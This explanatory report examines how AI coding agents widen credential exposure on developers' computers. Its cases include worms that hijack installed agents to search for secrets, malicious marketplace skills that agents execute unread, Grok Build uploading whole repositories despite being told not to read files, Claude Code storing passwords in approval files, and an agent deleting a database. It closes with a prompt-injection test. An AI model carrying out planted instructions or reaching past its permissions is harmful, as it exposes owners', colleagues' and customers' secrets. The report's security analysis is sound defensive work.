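The developer of the recipe program could tolerate losing the photographs and half-finished projects on their laptop. But the laptop probably holds a login for their employer's cloud account, a GitHub token that works on every project they contribute to, and a token for publishing the recipe program. It may also hold a copy of a customer database that they downloaded months ago to reproduce a bug and forgot to delete.

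Peled, a security researcher, told CyberScoop that developers often store such tokens where any program they start can read them. Malware "only needs one of them" to spread, Peled added.

An AI agent adds to the credentials on a developer's computer because it needs a key for its model provider and often others for the databases and services the developer has connected to it. Many coding agents also save a record of each session, and if the agent opened a settings file containing a password, the record may include that password. Skills and other add-ons bring in instructions or code from strangers. Permissions the developer granted months ago may still apply, including when a different program starts the agent.

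### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a set of free tools for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installations a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published altered versions on npm, and these stayed available for four hours, according to the maintainers' post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). The attackers had stolen Nx's publishing token through a mistake in an ordinary pipeline script, not through an agent. The altered packages searched each computer for secrets, tried to use any installed AI tools in the search, and published the results on GitHub.

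In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the security company Wiz reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. About two-thirds of those accounts belonged to organizations, so one developer's installation could expose the work of colleagues who had never used Nx. A few days later, someone used two people's accounts to publish over 500 of one organization's repositories. Most of the more than 50 large organizations that Wiz contacted had not known that the attack affected them.

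The AI tools contributed little to the attack. Roughly half the victims had at least one installed, usually Claude, but the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default settings confined it to the project's folder, which stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches returned only Nx's own harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches yielded, at most about 5% of the more than 2,000 exposed in the whole attack.

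That low share may rise, because current agents are much more capable than those of August 2025. The case also showed that a stranger's program can start agents that people set up for their own work and use the permissions their owners gave them.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

Three weeks after the Nx attack, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. It stole maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, so each infected maintainer passed it on to their own users. It needed a stolen token to spread, but no AI agent. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on September 16. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the number above 500.

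The worm returned on November 24, 2025, and GitGuardian later analyzed nearly 7,000 machines infected in that wave. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes more than 26,000 public repositories as compromised. The September worm had created new public repositories to hold what it stole, and many of the 26,000 were probably created the same way, so the figure should not be read as a number of victims.

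Further waves followed in 2026. The figures below for April to June come from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The August figures come from Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

| Wave in 2026 | Packages infected | Usual downloads |
|---|---|---|
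| April 29 | 4 packages for SAP's development tools | About 570,000 a week in total |
| May 11 | 169 on npm by the end of the day | Over 12.7 million a week for one of them |
| May 19 | 323 in about an hour | About 1.1 million a week for one of them |
| June 1 | At least 32 from Red Hat | About 80,000 a week in total |
| August | More than 400, or at least 868 in a different count | Over two billion a month in total |

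Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* lists 2,225 infected versions in what appears to be the same August wave. Reported totals differ partly because some count packages and others count infected versions, and one package can have several infected versions. The totals also grew as researchers kept looking.

The download figures measure how popular the packages normally are, not how many people the worm reached, so "two billion monthly installs" does not mean anything close to two billion infections. Nx gives a rough idea of the gap. At six million installations a week, it would normally be installed about 143,000 times in four hours, and Wiz's 1,700 users with published secrets are about 1% of that. As with Cline, many installations are automated repeats, and many projects stay on an older version until somebody updates them. The number of infected machines was probably higher than 1,700,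 because some people may have run the altered Nx without having anything published.

Newer versions of the worm took more from AI tools. Unit 42 found that the April 29 version collected settings for Claude and MCP servers. By August, a variant was searching 469 locations for credentials, including AI tools' settings, compared with 189 for earlier variants, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). On October 8, an infected version of the Tensorlake package also targeted Claude's settings, as Cross (2026) reported in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*.

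Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, describes one family of these worms as the first real-world supply-chain attack built to persist through coding agents' sessions. If so, removing the infected package may not clean the machine. Agents gave the worms more to steal and another place to persist, though the worms still spread through ordinary GitHub and publishing credentials.

### From one installation to GitHub's customers

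The May 11 wave of attacks began at TanStack, a group of widely used libraries for building websites. Attackers published 84 infected versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Seventy-seven minutes later, a contributor to Nx installed one of the infected versions.

The contributor was working on a project unrelated to Nx, but their computer held a GitHub token that worked on Nx's repositories. Hsu recounts in *Postmortem* that the attacker was using the token there within about a minute. On May 18, the attacker published an infected version of Nx Console, a code editor extension, under the contributor's name. It was available for less than 20 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and for about 36 minutes on a second one.

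One copy reached a GitHub employee. GitHub announced that a "poisoned" extension had compromised the employee's device, and ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console. The attackers claimed to have taken about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings in its *Investigation update* (2026). The attackers then advertised the code on a criminal forum, according to The Record's *GitHub confirms being hacked by TeamPCP, says customer data unaffected*.

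GitHub had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside its internal repositories, but some of those repositories contained excerpts from customers' support requests. As a precaution, GitHub replaced the key used to verify that Enterprise Server updates are genuine. Administrators at companies that run Enterprise Server, who had no connection with the Nx contributor, had to install the new key before they could update again.

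Installation counts are a poor guide to harm here. Microsoft recorded 28 installations of the infected extension, and the second marketplace recorded 41 downloads, but Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. Hsu notes that an activation is not an installation and that Microsoft's figure may omit updates, but Nx had not reconciled the figures when it published. Even if 28 were right, the attackers gained access to thousands of repositories through one of the affected machines.

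Other companies affected by the TanStack wave included OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs, according to ARY News. At Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had altered the code its users received. Unlike the attack on Nx, this one therefore doesn't seem to have spread to users through the company's software.

The post-mortem of the Nx Console attack doesn't mention an AI agent among the causes, but StepSecurity found that the malware targeted the settings of Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

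### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's users can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on offer and judged 341 (about 12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what looked like a single campaign. Most posed as useful add-ons and directed users to install software that steals passwords.

Koi counted listings rather than the people who installed them, so its figure doesn't show how many owners the campaign reached, let alone how many third parties. Agents' role is much clearer here than with the worms, because the marketplace exists only to serve agents. Instructions written for a person are harmless until the person follows them, but an agent may carry out the same instructions in a skill without anyone reading them first.

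An OpenClaw agent can have access to its owner's email and chat accounts, so a harmful skill can expose messages from everyone who writes to the owner. OpenClaw responded by having an outside malware-scanning service check the skills. This should catch known malicious programs, but a harmful instruction in plain English is harder to recognize because many legitimate skills also include instructions like "send the file to this address."

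### Grok Build's uploads

Passwords can also leave a developer's computer without a thief. Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On July 12, 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab showed that the tool was copying developers' whole repositories to the company's cloud storage, including their full history and any passwords saved in them. xAI had advertised that "nothing from your codebase" went to its servers during a session, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*.

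The researcher recorded what Grok Build sent. In one test, the researcher asked only for a short reply and told the agent not to read any files. Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway, and the researcher recovered from the upload a file that the agent had been told to leave alone. Gergely reports in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that switching off the setting that lets xAI use data to improve its model made no difference.

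In another test, on a 12-gigabyte repository of random files, the tool uploaded about 5.1 gigabytes to storage while exchanging only 192 kilobytes with the model. The researcher put the ratio at about 27,800 to one. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) gives 26,000, apparently because "gigabyte" has two definitions. The upload didn't depend on what the agent needed to read, which matters more than the ratio, because the ratio depends mostly on how large a repository the researcher chose.

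The consequences depended on where people ran the tool. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who started it in the folder holding all their personal files and watched it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". SSH keys let someone log in to other computers, so the upload could also put other users of those computers at risk. A developer who ran the tool on an employer's project would have uploaded the employer's code and any customer records saved in it.

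xAI responded within days, though not very informatively. It stopped the uploads with a setting on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. According to the company's statement, quoted by CyberInsider, it had disabled data retention by default for all users on July 12 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised that everything uploaded earlier would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company also said it never retained code from customers who had signed agreements against retention. On July 15 it published the tool's source code, which lets outsiders check what the program does on their own machines.

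Outsiders cannot check the deletion in the same way, and The Next Web reported that no independent audit had confirmed it. Axios listed other unknowns, including how many users were affected, how long the company had stored their data, and whether anyone had looked at it. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely reasonably objected that this doesn't explain uploading passwords and a project's entire history. The researcher was careful not to claim that xAI had trained models on the code, which the tests could not show.

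There is no public evidence that the uploads harmed a third party. But people whose passwords were in a repository had to consider replacing them, because deleting the uploads doesn't prove that nobody saw the passwords first. The case doesn't fit the definition of a safety failure well, because the language model made no mistake. The program around it sent the files regardless of what the model did, so telling the agent not to open a file gave no protection.

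Grok Build went much further than its competitors, but "local" is a slightly misleading word for most coding agents. They run commands on the laptop but send what they read to a model on someone else's computers. Sonar notes that if an agent reads a settings file, the passwords in it can end up in the logs of the model provider and any service in between. If the file also held customers' details, the owner has to rely on the provider to delete them.

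### Would this have happened without agents?

A skeptic could say that these are mostly ordinary supply-chain attacks with an AI tool somewhere in the picture. There is a good deal to this. Hsu identifies four causes of the Nx Console compromise and argues that removing any one of them would have prevented it:

- TanStack's pipeline had a weakness that let attackers publish infected packages.
- The contributor's project was set to refuse packages less than seven days old, but an outdated installation program ignored the setting.
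- Any program on the contributor's computer could get at the GitHub token.
- One person could publish Nx Console without a colleague's approval.

All four would have been equally dangerous on a computer that had never run an agent. The first Shai-Hulud worm spread without one, and the attackers who compromised Nx in 2025 would have obtained nearly all the same secrets without one. So the skeptic is right about the cause of the package worms, and a developer who deletes their agent will still have a publishing token on their laptop.

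The objection fails for the malicious skills and Grok Build, since neither could have existed without agents. The intruder also probably got in through Cline's bug-sorting helper.

An AI agent on its owner's computer already has permission to do things a criminal would like done. The owner has more control over this problem than over criminals' use of AI.

It is harder to tell whether agents make a developer's computer more likely to be infected. Wiz found AI tools on about half of the victims' machines, but this can't show whether the tools raised the risk unless we also know how many unaffected Nx users had them. If half of all Nx users did, the victims were no more likely than other users to have the tools.

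Infected packages are often available for only a few hours, so an AI agent could plausibly raise the risk of installing one by fetching packages more often than a developer would. Suppose a bad version of a library is available for four hours in a given week. A developer who fetches the latest version at five random times that week has about an 11% chance of getting the bad version at least once. For an agent that does so 50 times, the chance is about 70%. These frequencies are invented, and real installations don't happen at random times or always fetch the latest version. Waiting seven days before installing any new version would remove the difference in this example, provided that the installation program enforces the wait.

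## Why does the change go unnoticed?

Attackers reached GitHub through the laptop of an Nx contributor who was working on an unrelated project at the time. That much access usually builds up on one computer through steps that seem too small to be decisions about risk, and an AI agent adds more of these steps.

When the recipe program was new, its developer was the only user, the repository was private, and the agent asked before running each command. Suppose that in March the developer gets tired of approving tests and lets the agent run them without asking. Soon afterward, the developer also lets it send changes to the repository without asking. In May the developer connects an email account so that the agent can read a friend's bug reports. In July somebody asks for a copy, so the developer makes the repository public. In September the developer starts a second project by copying the first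 one's settings. By autumn the agent can change software on strangers' computers with little supervision, although the developer never decided to allow that.

Later steps can change what an earlier permission allows. In March, the developer gives the agent permission to send changes to a private repository, which affects almost nobody else. After July, the same permission lets the agent publish. The developer sees no new prompt because the permission was already granted.

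Connecting accounts has a similar effect. If an agent can read from and write to three accounts, information can travel by nine routes, counting those from an account back to itself. Connecting a fourth adds seven routes, for a total of 16, but the owner is probably thinking only about the new account.

Habits also spread by copying. Agents at one software vendor turned a public workaround into a skill, which Glow found they then used for every task. Permissions can keep working after the reason for them is gone. For example, a publishing token still worked after Cline had removed its bug-sorting helper.

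### A saved approval with a password in it

In early November 2026, Apiiro, which sells software security products, measured what accumulates when owners choose "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code's permission prompts (*Coding Agents Are Leaking Your Secrets to GitHub*). Claude Code can then save a rule in a settings file in the project's folder, which lets it run matching commands in later sessions without asking. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that some rules cover a whole family of commands, while others consist of one exact command. If that command contains a password, Claude Code saves the password too, as readable text.

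Cornelißen (2026) gives an everyday example in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*. A developer asks the agent to look something up in the staging database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, and the developer approves it permanently. The developer wanted to avoid being asked again the next day and had no reason to think about where the approval would be stored.

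When Claude Code first writes the file in a repository, it tries to keep the file private by setting git on that computer to leave it out of the project's history. This setting isn't copied with the project, so it fails if somebody continues the work on another machine. Cornelißen adds that it can also fail if the folder becomes a repository only later. Once the file is in the history, git keeps tracking it, and new approvals can enter the history without any warning to the owner. If the repository is or becomes public, the file is public too.

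Apiiro reproduced the password saving with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. It attributes the behavior to Claude Code rather than to the model, according to IT Post's Japanese report on the study, *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote complete approved commands into a project file by default. A more careful model might avoid putting passwords in commands, but the program would still handle approvals the same way.

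### Files, secrets and repositories

Apiiro searched public code on GitHub from November 1 to 3. Its main counts measure different things, and reports sometimes confuse them.

| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185 |
| Copies containing at least one secret | 1,122 (1.1%) |
| Different secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Additional secrets found only in older versions of the file | 734 |
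| All secrets, including shared settings and saved agent conversations | 2,539 in 1,994 repositories |

The summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but that is the number of files. The correct number of secrets is 1,379, because adding the 1,160 that the summary lists from elsewhere gives Apiiro's total of 2,539.

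Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree that the value was a secret. Of the 1,379 secrets, 636 matched a key format and 743 were passwords or tokens next to a server address.

Apiiro did not test any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. After Apiiro warned one company, it confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian, which does test keys, had confirmed that 8.8% of the secrets it found in MCP configuration files worked. At that rate, about 120 of the secrets Apiiro found would work, but this is only a rough estimate because the two companies searched different files and counted differently.

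More than a third of the secrets would give direct access to a database if they worked. They include 379 database passwords and 122 service keys for Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Apiiro also found the owner's password for a medical-records database. If that password was still valid, the security of patients' records depended on a choice somebody had made to avoid being asked the same question again. Apiiro has not reported that anyone misused any of the secrets, so the study shows exposure but not harm to third parties.

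Every file with a secret was still in the main copy of its repository when Apiiro checked. The file had been there for at least 217 days in half of those repositories, and for more than a year in 118 of them. Some of the secrets may be newer than the files, because an owner can add approvals long after the file first appears.

An owner who deletes a file containing a secret no longer sees the secret in the project, but strangers can still read it in the file's earlier versions. The 734 additional secrets were in the histories of 509 repositories, usually because somebody had deleted the file but not its earlier versions. Other people had also made 211 copies of 74 of these repositories, with the same secrets in them.

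Scanning would have helped only some of these owners. Apiiro ran two common secret scanners on the 1,122 files. According to IT Post, one flagged 564, the other flagged 643, and 215 got past both. Together they caught about 81% of the files, but an owner who used only one had a 50% or 57% chance of a warning, depending on the scanner. Scanners easily recognize keys with a standard format, but a password in the middle of a command can look like an ordinary word.

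### Why larger files held more secrets

The study's best evidence of gradual change is that larger files were more likely to hold a secret. About one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held one, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. According to Cornelißen, this is because the file collects more the longer people use Claude Code and dismiss its questions.

That is probably right, but it does not require anyone to become less careful. Suppose that each saved approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a secret, however experienced the owner is. The chance that a file with n approvals contains at least one is

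1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each approval has the same independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 0.2% with two approvals and about 9.5% with 100. These inputs are invented, but they produce a difference much like the one Apiiro found.

The secrets may also partly account for the larger files, because exact commands with passwords and server addresses tend to be long. A project that uses several databases also gives its owner more commands to approve and more passwords to expose. Apiiro compared different files at one time and did not follow individual owners, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

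A developer who checked the file in the first week and found two harmless rules would have been right to conclude that it was safe at the time. The file then grew in a folder that people seldom open.

### Earlier warnings and Anthropic's reply

In February 2026, a developer writing for the security site ironPeak described approving Claude Code's requests after looking at each for "half a second". The developer noticed only later that the settings file, which contained secrets, had gone into a repository.

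The security company Lakera found the same problem in software packages. In *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, Lakera credits Kirill Efimov with first spotting the files in npm packages. Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of those files, in 30 packages, held credentials that TechTalks describes as live.

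That is about 8% of the files, compared with Apiiro's 1.1%. The gap could come from different rules for counting secrets, or from differences between people who publish packages and people who only keep code on GitHub. Either way, a registry spreads the mistake further than a repository, because everyone who installs the package gets the file.

Specialists could overlook the problem too. The security company UpGuard examined 18,470 public copies of the settings file to learn what owners allowed their agents to do, and stated that such files hold no credentials. Apiiro's count contradicts this, but the mistake is understandable because the file is meant to list permissions and, at Apiiro's rate, about 99 in 100 copies would contain no credentials.

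Apiiro says users had been reporting the behavior to Anthropic since August 2025 without an answer. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News on November 7, 2026. Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved approvals. The team was looking at ways to prevent the problem, Cherny said, possibly by having auto mode catch such cases or by adding a basic scan for secrets, but he gave no date for a change.

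Cherny also defended the existing design. According to IT Post, he pointed out that Claude Code sets git to ignore the file, and said that people had created and added the public copies by hand. But Apiiro concludes that Claude often adds the file itself. In 539 of 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, Claude was listed as a co-author of a saved change to the file.

Both accounts could be true of the same repository. A developer may have added the file once by hand, and the agent may have included each new version when it saved the rest of its work. Co-authorship shows that Claude helped prepare a change, but not whether the developer had asked it to include everything in the folder. Claude Code's instructions warn the model against saving some well-known password files in a repository, but Cornelißen notes that the warning does not cover Claude Code's own settings file.

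### What Anthropic's figures say about approval

Cherny advised people to use auto mode instead of saved permission rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already cited "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, as a reason to move away from frequent prompts. The developer at ironPeak described much the same thing as a user.

Users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses alongside Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. This figure doesn't prove that people click without looking. If one request in 1,000 would harm somebody, a reviewer who refused only the harmful requests would accept 99.9%, and a person who never read any would accept 100%. Real users refuse far more often than either, perhaps because they want the agent to do the job differently. To measure attention,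 Anthropic would need to know how often users refuse the requests they should refuse.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy comes closer to showing a habit forming. Users turned on full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, and by their 750th session they used it in over 40% of sessions. Anthropic calls this rise "a steady accumulation of trust", but says part of it may come from people setting up the tool the way they prefer once they know how it works.

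The average use of automatic approval could also rise with experience even if nobody's habits changed, because the heaviest users may have favored it from the beginning. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, about five months before Anthropic published them, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. Only comparing the same people early and late in their use would settle this.

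gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) gives two other figures that often appear next to these: people supervise 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions are irreversible. Despite the title, both percentages come from the sample of customers' agents described earlier, not from people using Claude Code on their laptops. The 0.8% therefore can't be combined with the 40% to estimate how many irreversible actions Claude Code's experienced users let through. An action counts as supervised if it has some human involvement, which is a much looser standard than a person reading each command.

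The Hacker News wrote in November that Claude Code asks by default before running most commands, but according to Anthropic's current manual, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode. Auto mode's review by a second model may well be safer than review by a tired person and should lead to fewer saved commands. But an owner who has never chosen a mode now starts with less personal oversight than a newcomer had in 2025, without having built up any trust first.

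### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of how risk can grow this way without anyone choosing it is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It examines how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had to keep hot gas from escaping. After several earlier flights, engineers found seal damage that the design did not allow for. They analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, the next shuttle came back safely, and they came to expect damage that had once surprised them.

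Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She found that people had largely followed NASA's procedures and that each judgment seemed reasonable given the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Outsiders looking back could see much more easily how far the judgments had moved from the original standard.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who tests AI systems, applied the idea to agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as dependable, although they know it is not. When nothing bad happens, they take this as evidence of safety and remove more human checks. Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps its checks may fall behind one that drops them. Rehberger is mainly concerned with attackers, and warns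 that a system nobody has attacked successfully may still be easy to attack.

The idea fits some personal deployments better than others. It fits Willison well because he felt guilty about production code he hadn't read and knew he was departing from his own standard. It fits the owners in Apiiro's study less well. NASA's engineers saw the damaged seals and explained them away, but most of these owners probably never saw the password in the file, so they had no warning sign to accept.

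Anthropic may be closer to Vaughan's case than its users are, if Apiiro is right that reports went unanswered for over a year. A flaw that causes no publicized harm is easy to leave for later. But this would be normalization in Vaughan's sense only if Anthropic's staff considered the reports and judged the risk acceptable, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did that or did not get to the reports.

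A person running an agent alone usually has no inspections and no colleague to object, while NASA had both. The agency recovered its boosters and inspected the seals after flights, and engineers could object at a formal review before the next launch.

### Complacency or reasonable learning?

Giving an agent more freedom after it has worked well can be reasonable. People do the same with new employees, and someone who still approved every harmless test after 750 sessions would be wasting time. The agents have also improved. Anthropic concluded in its February study that the freedom people give models "lags behind what they can handle". If so, many users are too cautious. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the models, but the possibility is worth taking seriously.

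Experienced users interrupted agents more often, which supports this more favorable view because it suggests that many had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising. Resilient Cyber likewise argues that the data are more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

How much should a clean record reassure an owner? Suppose that an agent has completed 750 sessions without a serious mistake, that the sessions are independent, and that each carries the same risk p. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

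(1 − p)⁷⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.4%, or one session in 250. The record is good evidence that serious mistakes are rarer than that. But at five sessions a day, one in 250 would still mean a serious mistake every 50 days. The owner can reasonably conclude that the agent is not a constant danger, though not that it is safe to leave alone with a customer database.

The calculation also assumes that the owner would have noticed a mistake, which is the weakest point in the argument for learning. If an agent breaks the owner's program, the owner finds out when it stops working and can learn from that, but if the agent publishes a password, everything keeps working. Half of the repositories in Apiiro's study had contained the file for seven months or more, and their owners may have counted every session in that time as a success. Interrupting the agent more often doesn't help either, because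 people interrupt when they see something wrong.

Owners can learn quite accurately how often an agent damages their own work while learning almost nothing about how often it affects third parties. Anthropic did not test whether experienced users miss more harmful requests than newcomers do, so the available figures do not show widespread complacency. They also do not show that users have learned to trust agents only where it is safe, because the usage data do not include harm that neither the owner nor Anthropic could see.

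Even a record with no hidden mistakes applies only to the deployment that produced it. The recipe developer's agent worked well all spring, when the repository was private and the developer was the only user. After July, those sessions are still good evidence that the agent can run the tests, but it never published anything to strangers in them.

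## How often does this happen, and how strong is the evidence?

One owner's clean record shows very little about harm to other people, so researchers have pooled cases from many owners. Almost all of those are cases that somebody made public.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and news reports, and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 as duplicates. Every record has a source they could open and a supporting quotation. One person settled the labels, and a second checked them all. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check could catch slips but doesn't show that two people working separately would have agreed.

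The labels distinguish realized harm, in which a person or organization actually suffered a consequence, from demonstration. Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database is realized harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The attack worked on a real product, but the registry lists it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

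| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that a researcher disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 safety failures but in only 5 of the 285 researcher disclosures and demonstrations. This mostly reflects how people find and report cases. Researchers look for weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and people seldom report a mistake that hurt nobody. If PocketOS's agent had tried to delete the database and failed, the registry would probably have no record of it.

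The 87 also include many machines that aren't AI agents in the sense used here, because the registry covers physical autonomous systems too. Generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves had 38 safety failures, 34 of them with realized harm. Some of those 34 may have harmed no third party, because the "real party" can be the owner.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in what they collect and how they label it. They don't use the registry to make agents look dangerous, and they warn repeatedly that its counts don't measure risk. Their employer could benefit more from their conclusion that existing tests leave gaps.

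### Why a share of records is not a failure rate

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate because nobody has counted the tasks in which an agent could have failed. Thirty-four harmful failures would be alarming if agents had attempted a thousand such tasks, but negligible if they had attempted a billion.

What enters the registry also depends on publicity. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Excluding that site would raise the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%, with no change in how agents behaved.

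News attention also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident data, cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, says that public interest in AI brings in more incident reports, but that incidents stop being news once they become routine. It suggests that underreporting is the larger effect.

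*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This rise is hard to interpret because agents may have become more popular, more harmful or more newsworthy.

Each record also counts once, whether it covers one victim or thousands. Among the five researcher cases with realized harm, one involved code that ran on 16 people's machines without their consent, and another involved more than 30,000 downloads. A third, in which somebody used an exposed token to publish an unauthorized package, looks like the Cline incident, which had roughly 4,000 downloads. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), for GitGuardian's entire annual count of leaked secrets.

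### What other databases add

General incident databases are larger, but they count different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for the first two databases below, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) provides those for the OECD.

| Database | Size in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 | Alleged harms and near misses involving AI |
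| AIAAIC repository | 2,249 | Incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Harms, and events that could plausibly lead to harm, from news coverage |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Agent incidents and demonstrated weaknesses |

The OECD's total is about six times that of the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor sometimes records a broad story as well as the individual incidents in it, so the gap doesn't measure how many incidents the smaller database missed. *A pragmatic classification framework* still treats such totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported.

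The gaps in incident data are probably worst for personal deployments. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A hobbyist whose agent deletes a stranger's booking is much less likely to make the news than a large company.

The overlap between two databases gives a rough idea of what both missed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues took 20 incidents from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database whose titles contained the word "agent". Only six were in both. The AI Incident Database had therefore found 6 of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it had found the same share of all such incidents, its 16 would imply a total of

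20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53.

The two databases had 30 different incidents between them, so about 23 more would be missing from both, for a total of 53. This assumes that the databases find incidents independently, but both rely on public reports and probably miss the same obscure cases, which makes 53 too low. Matching by title could make the estimate too high, since some incidents may be in both databases but have "agent" in only one title. Neither correction covers harm that nobody reported.

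Individual reports can also be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared 253 incidents with the most detailed sources available and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

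In the registry, realized harm appears to rise steeply with autonomy, from 8% of records about assistants to 54% of records about fully autonomous systems. But the share of records that came from researchers also changes with autonomy.

| How independently the system acted | Records | From researchers | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 92% | 8% |
| Needed approval for important actions | 25 | 92% | 8% |
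| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 69% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 44% | 54% |

Researchers' cases hardly ever involve harm, so a group with fewer of them will have a higher share of harmful cases even if autonomy has no effect. Among safety failures alone, the share that caused harm does not rise with autonomy. All four failures involving assistants caused harm, compared with 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems.

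Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares across the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of attacks, safety failures and research. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table, with no steady rise. But this doesn't show autonomy is safe. The group that needed approval has only three records of safety failures and real attacks combined in the whole registry, far too few for a reliable adjustment. An agent that takes more steps without supervision also has more chances to do damage, and the registry can't measure how much that matters.

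### Tests with an attacker in every case

Developers can test agents before release, but many tests cover only attacks. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely known test of prompt injection. It combines 62 attacks with 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use, which gives 1,054 cases. Each case hides an attacker's instruction in what the tool returns.

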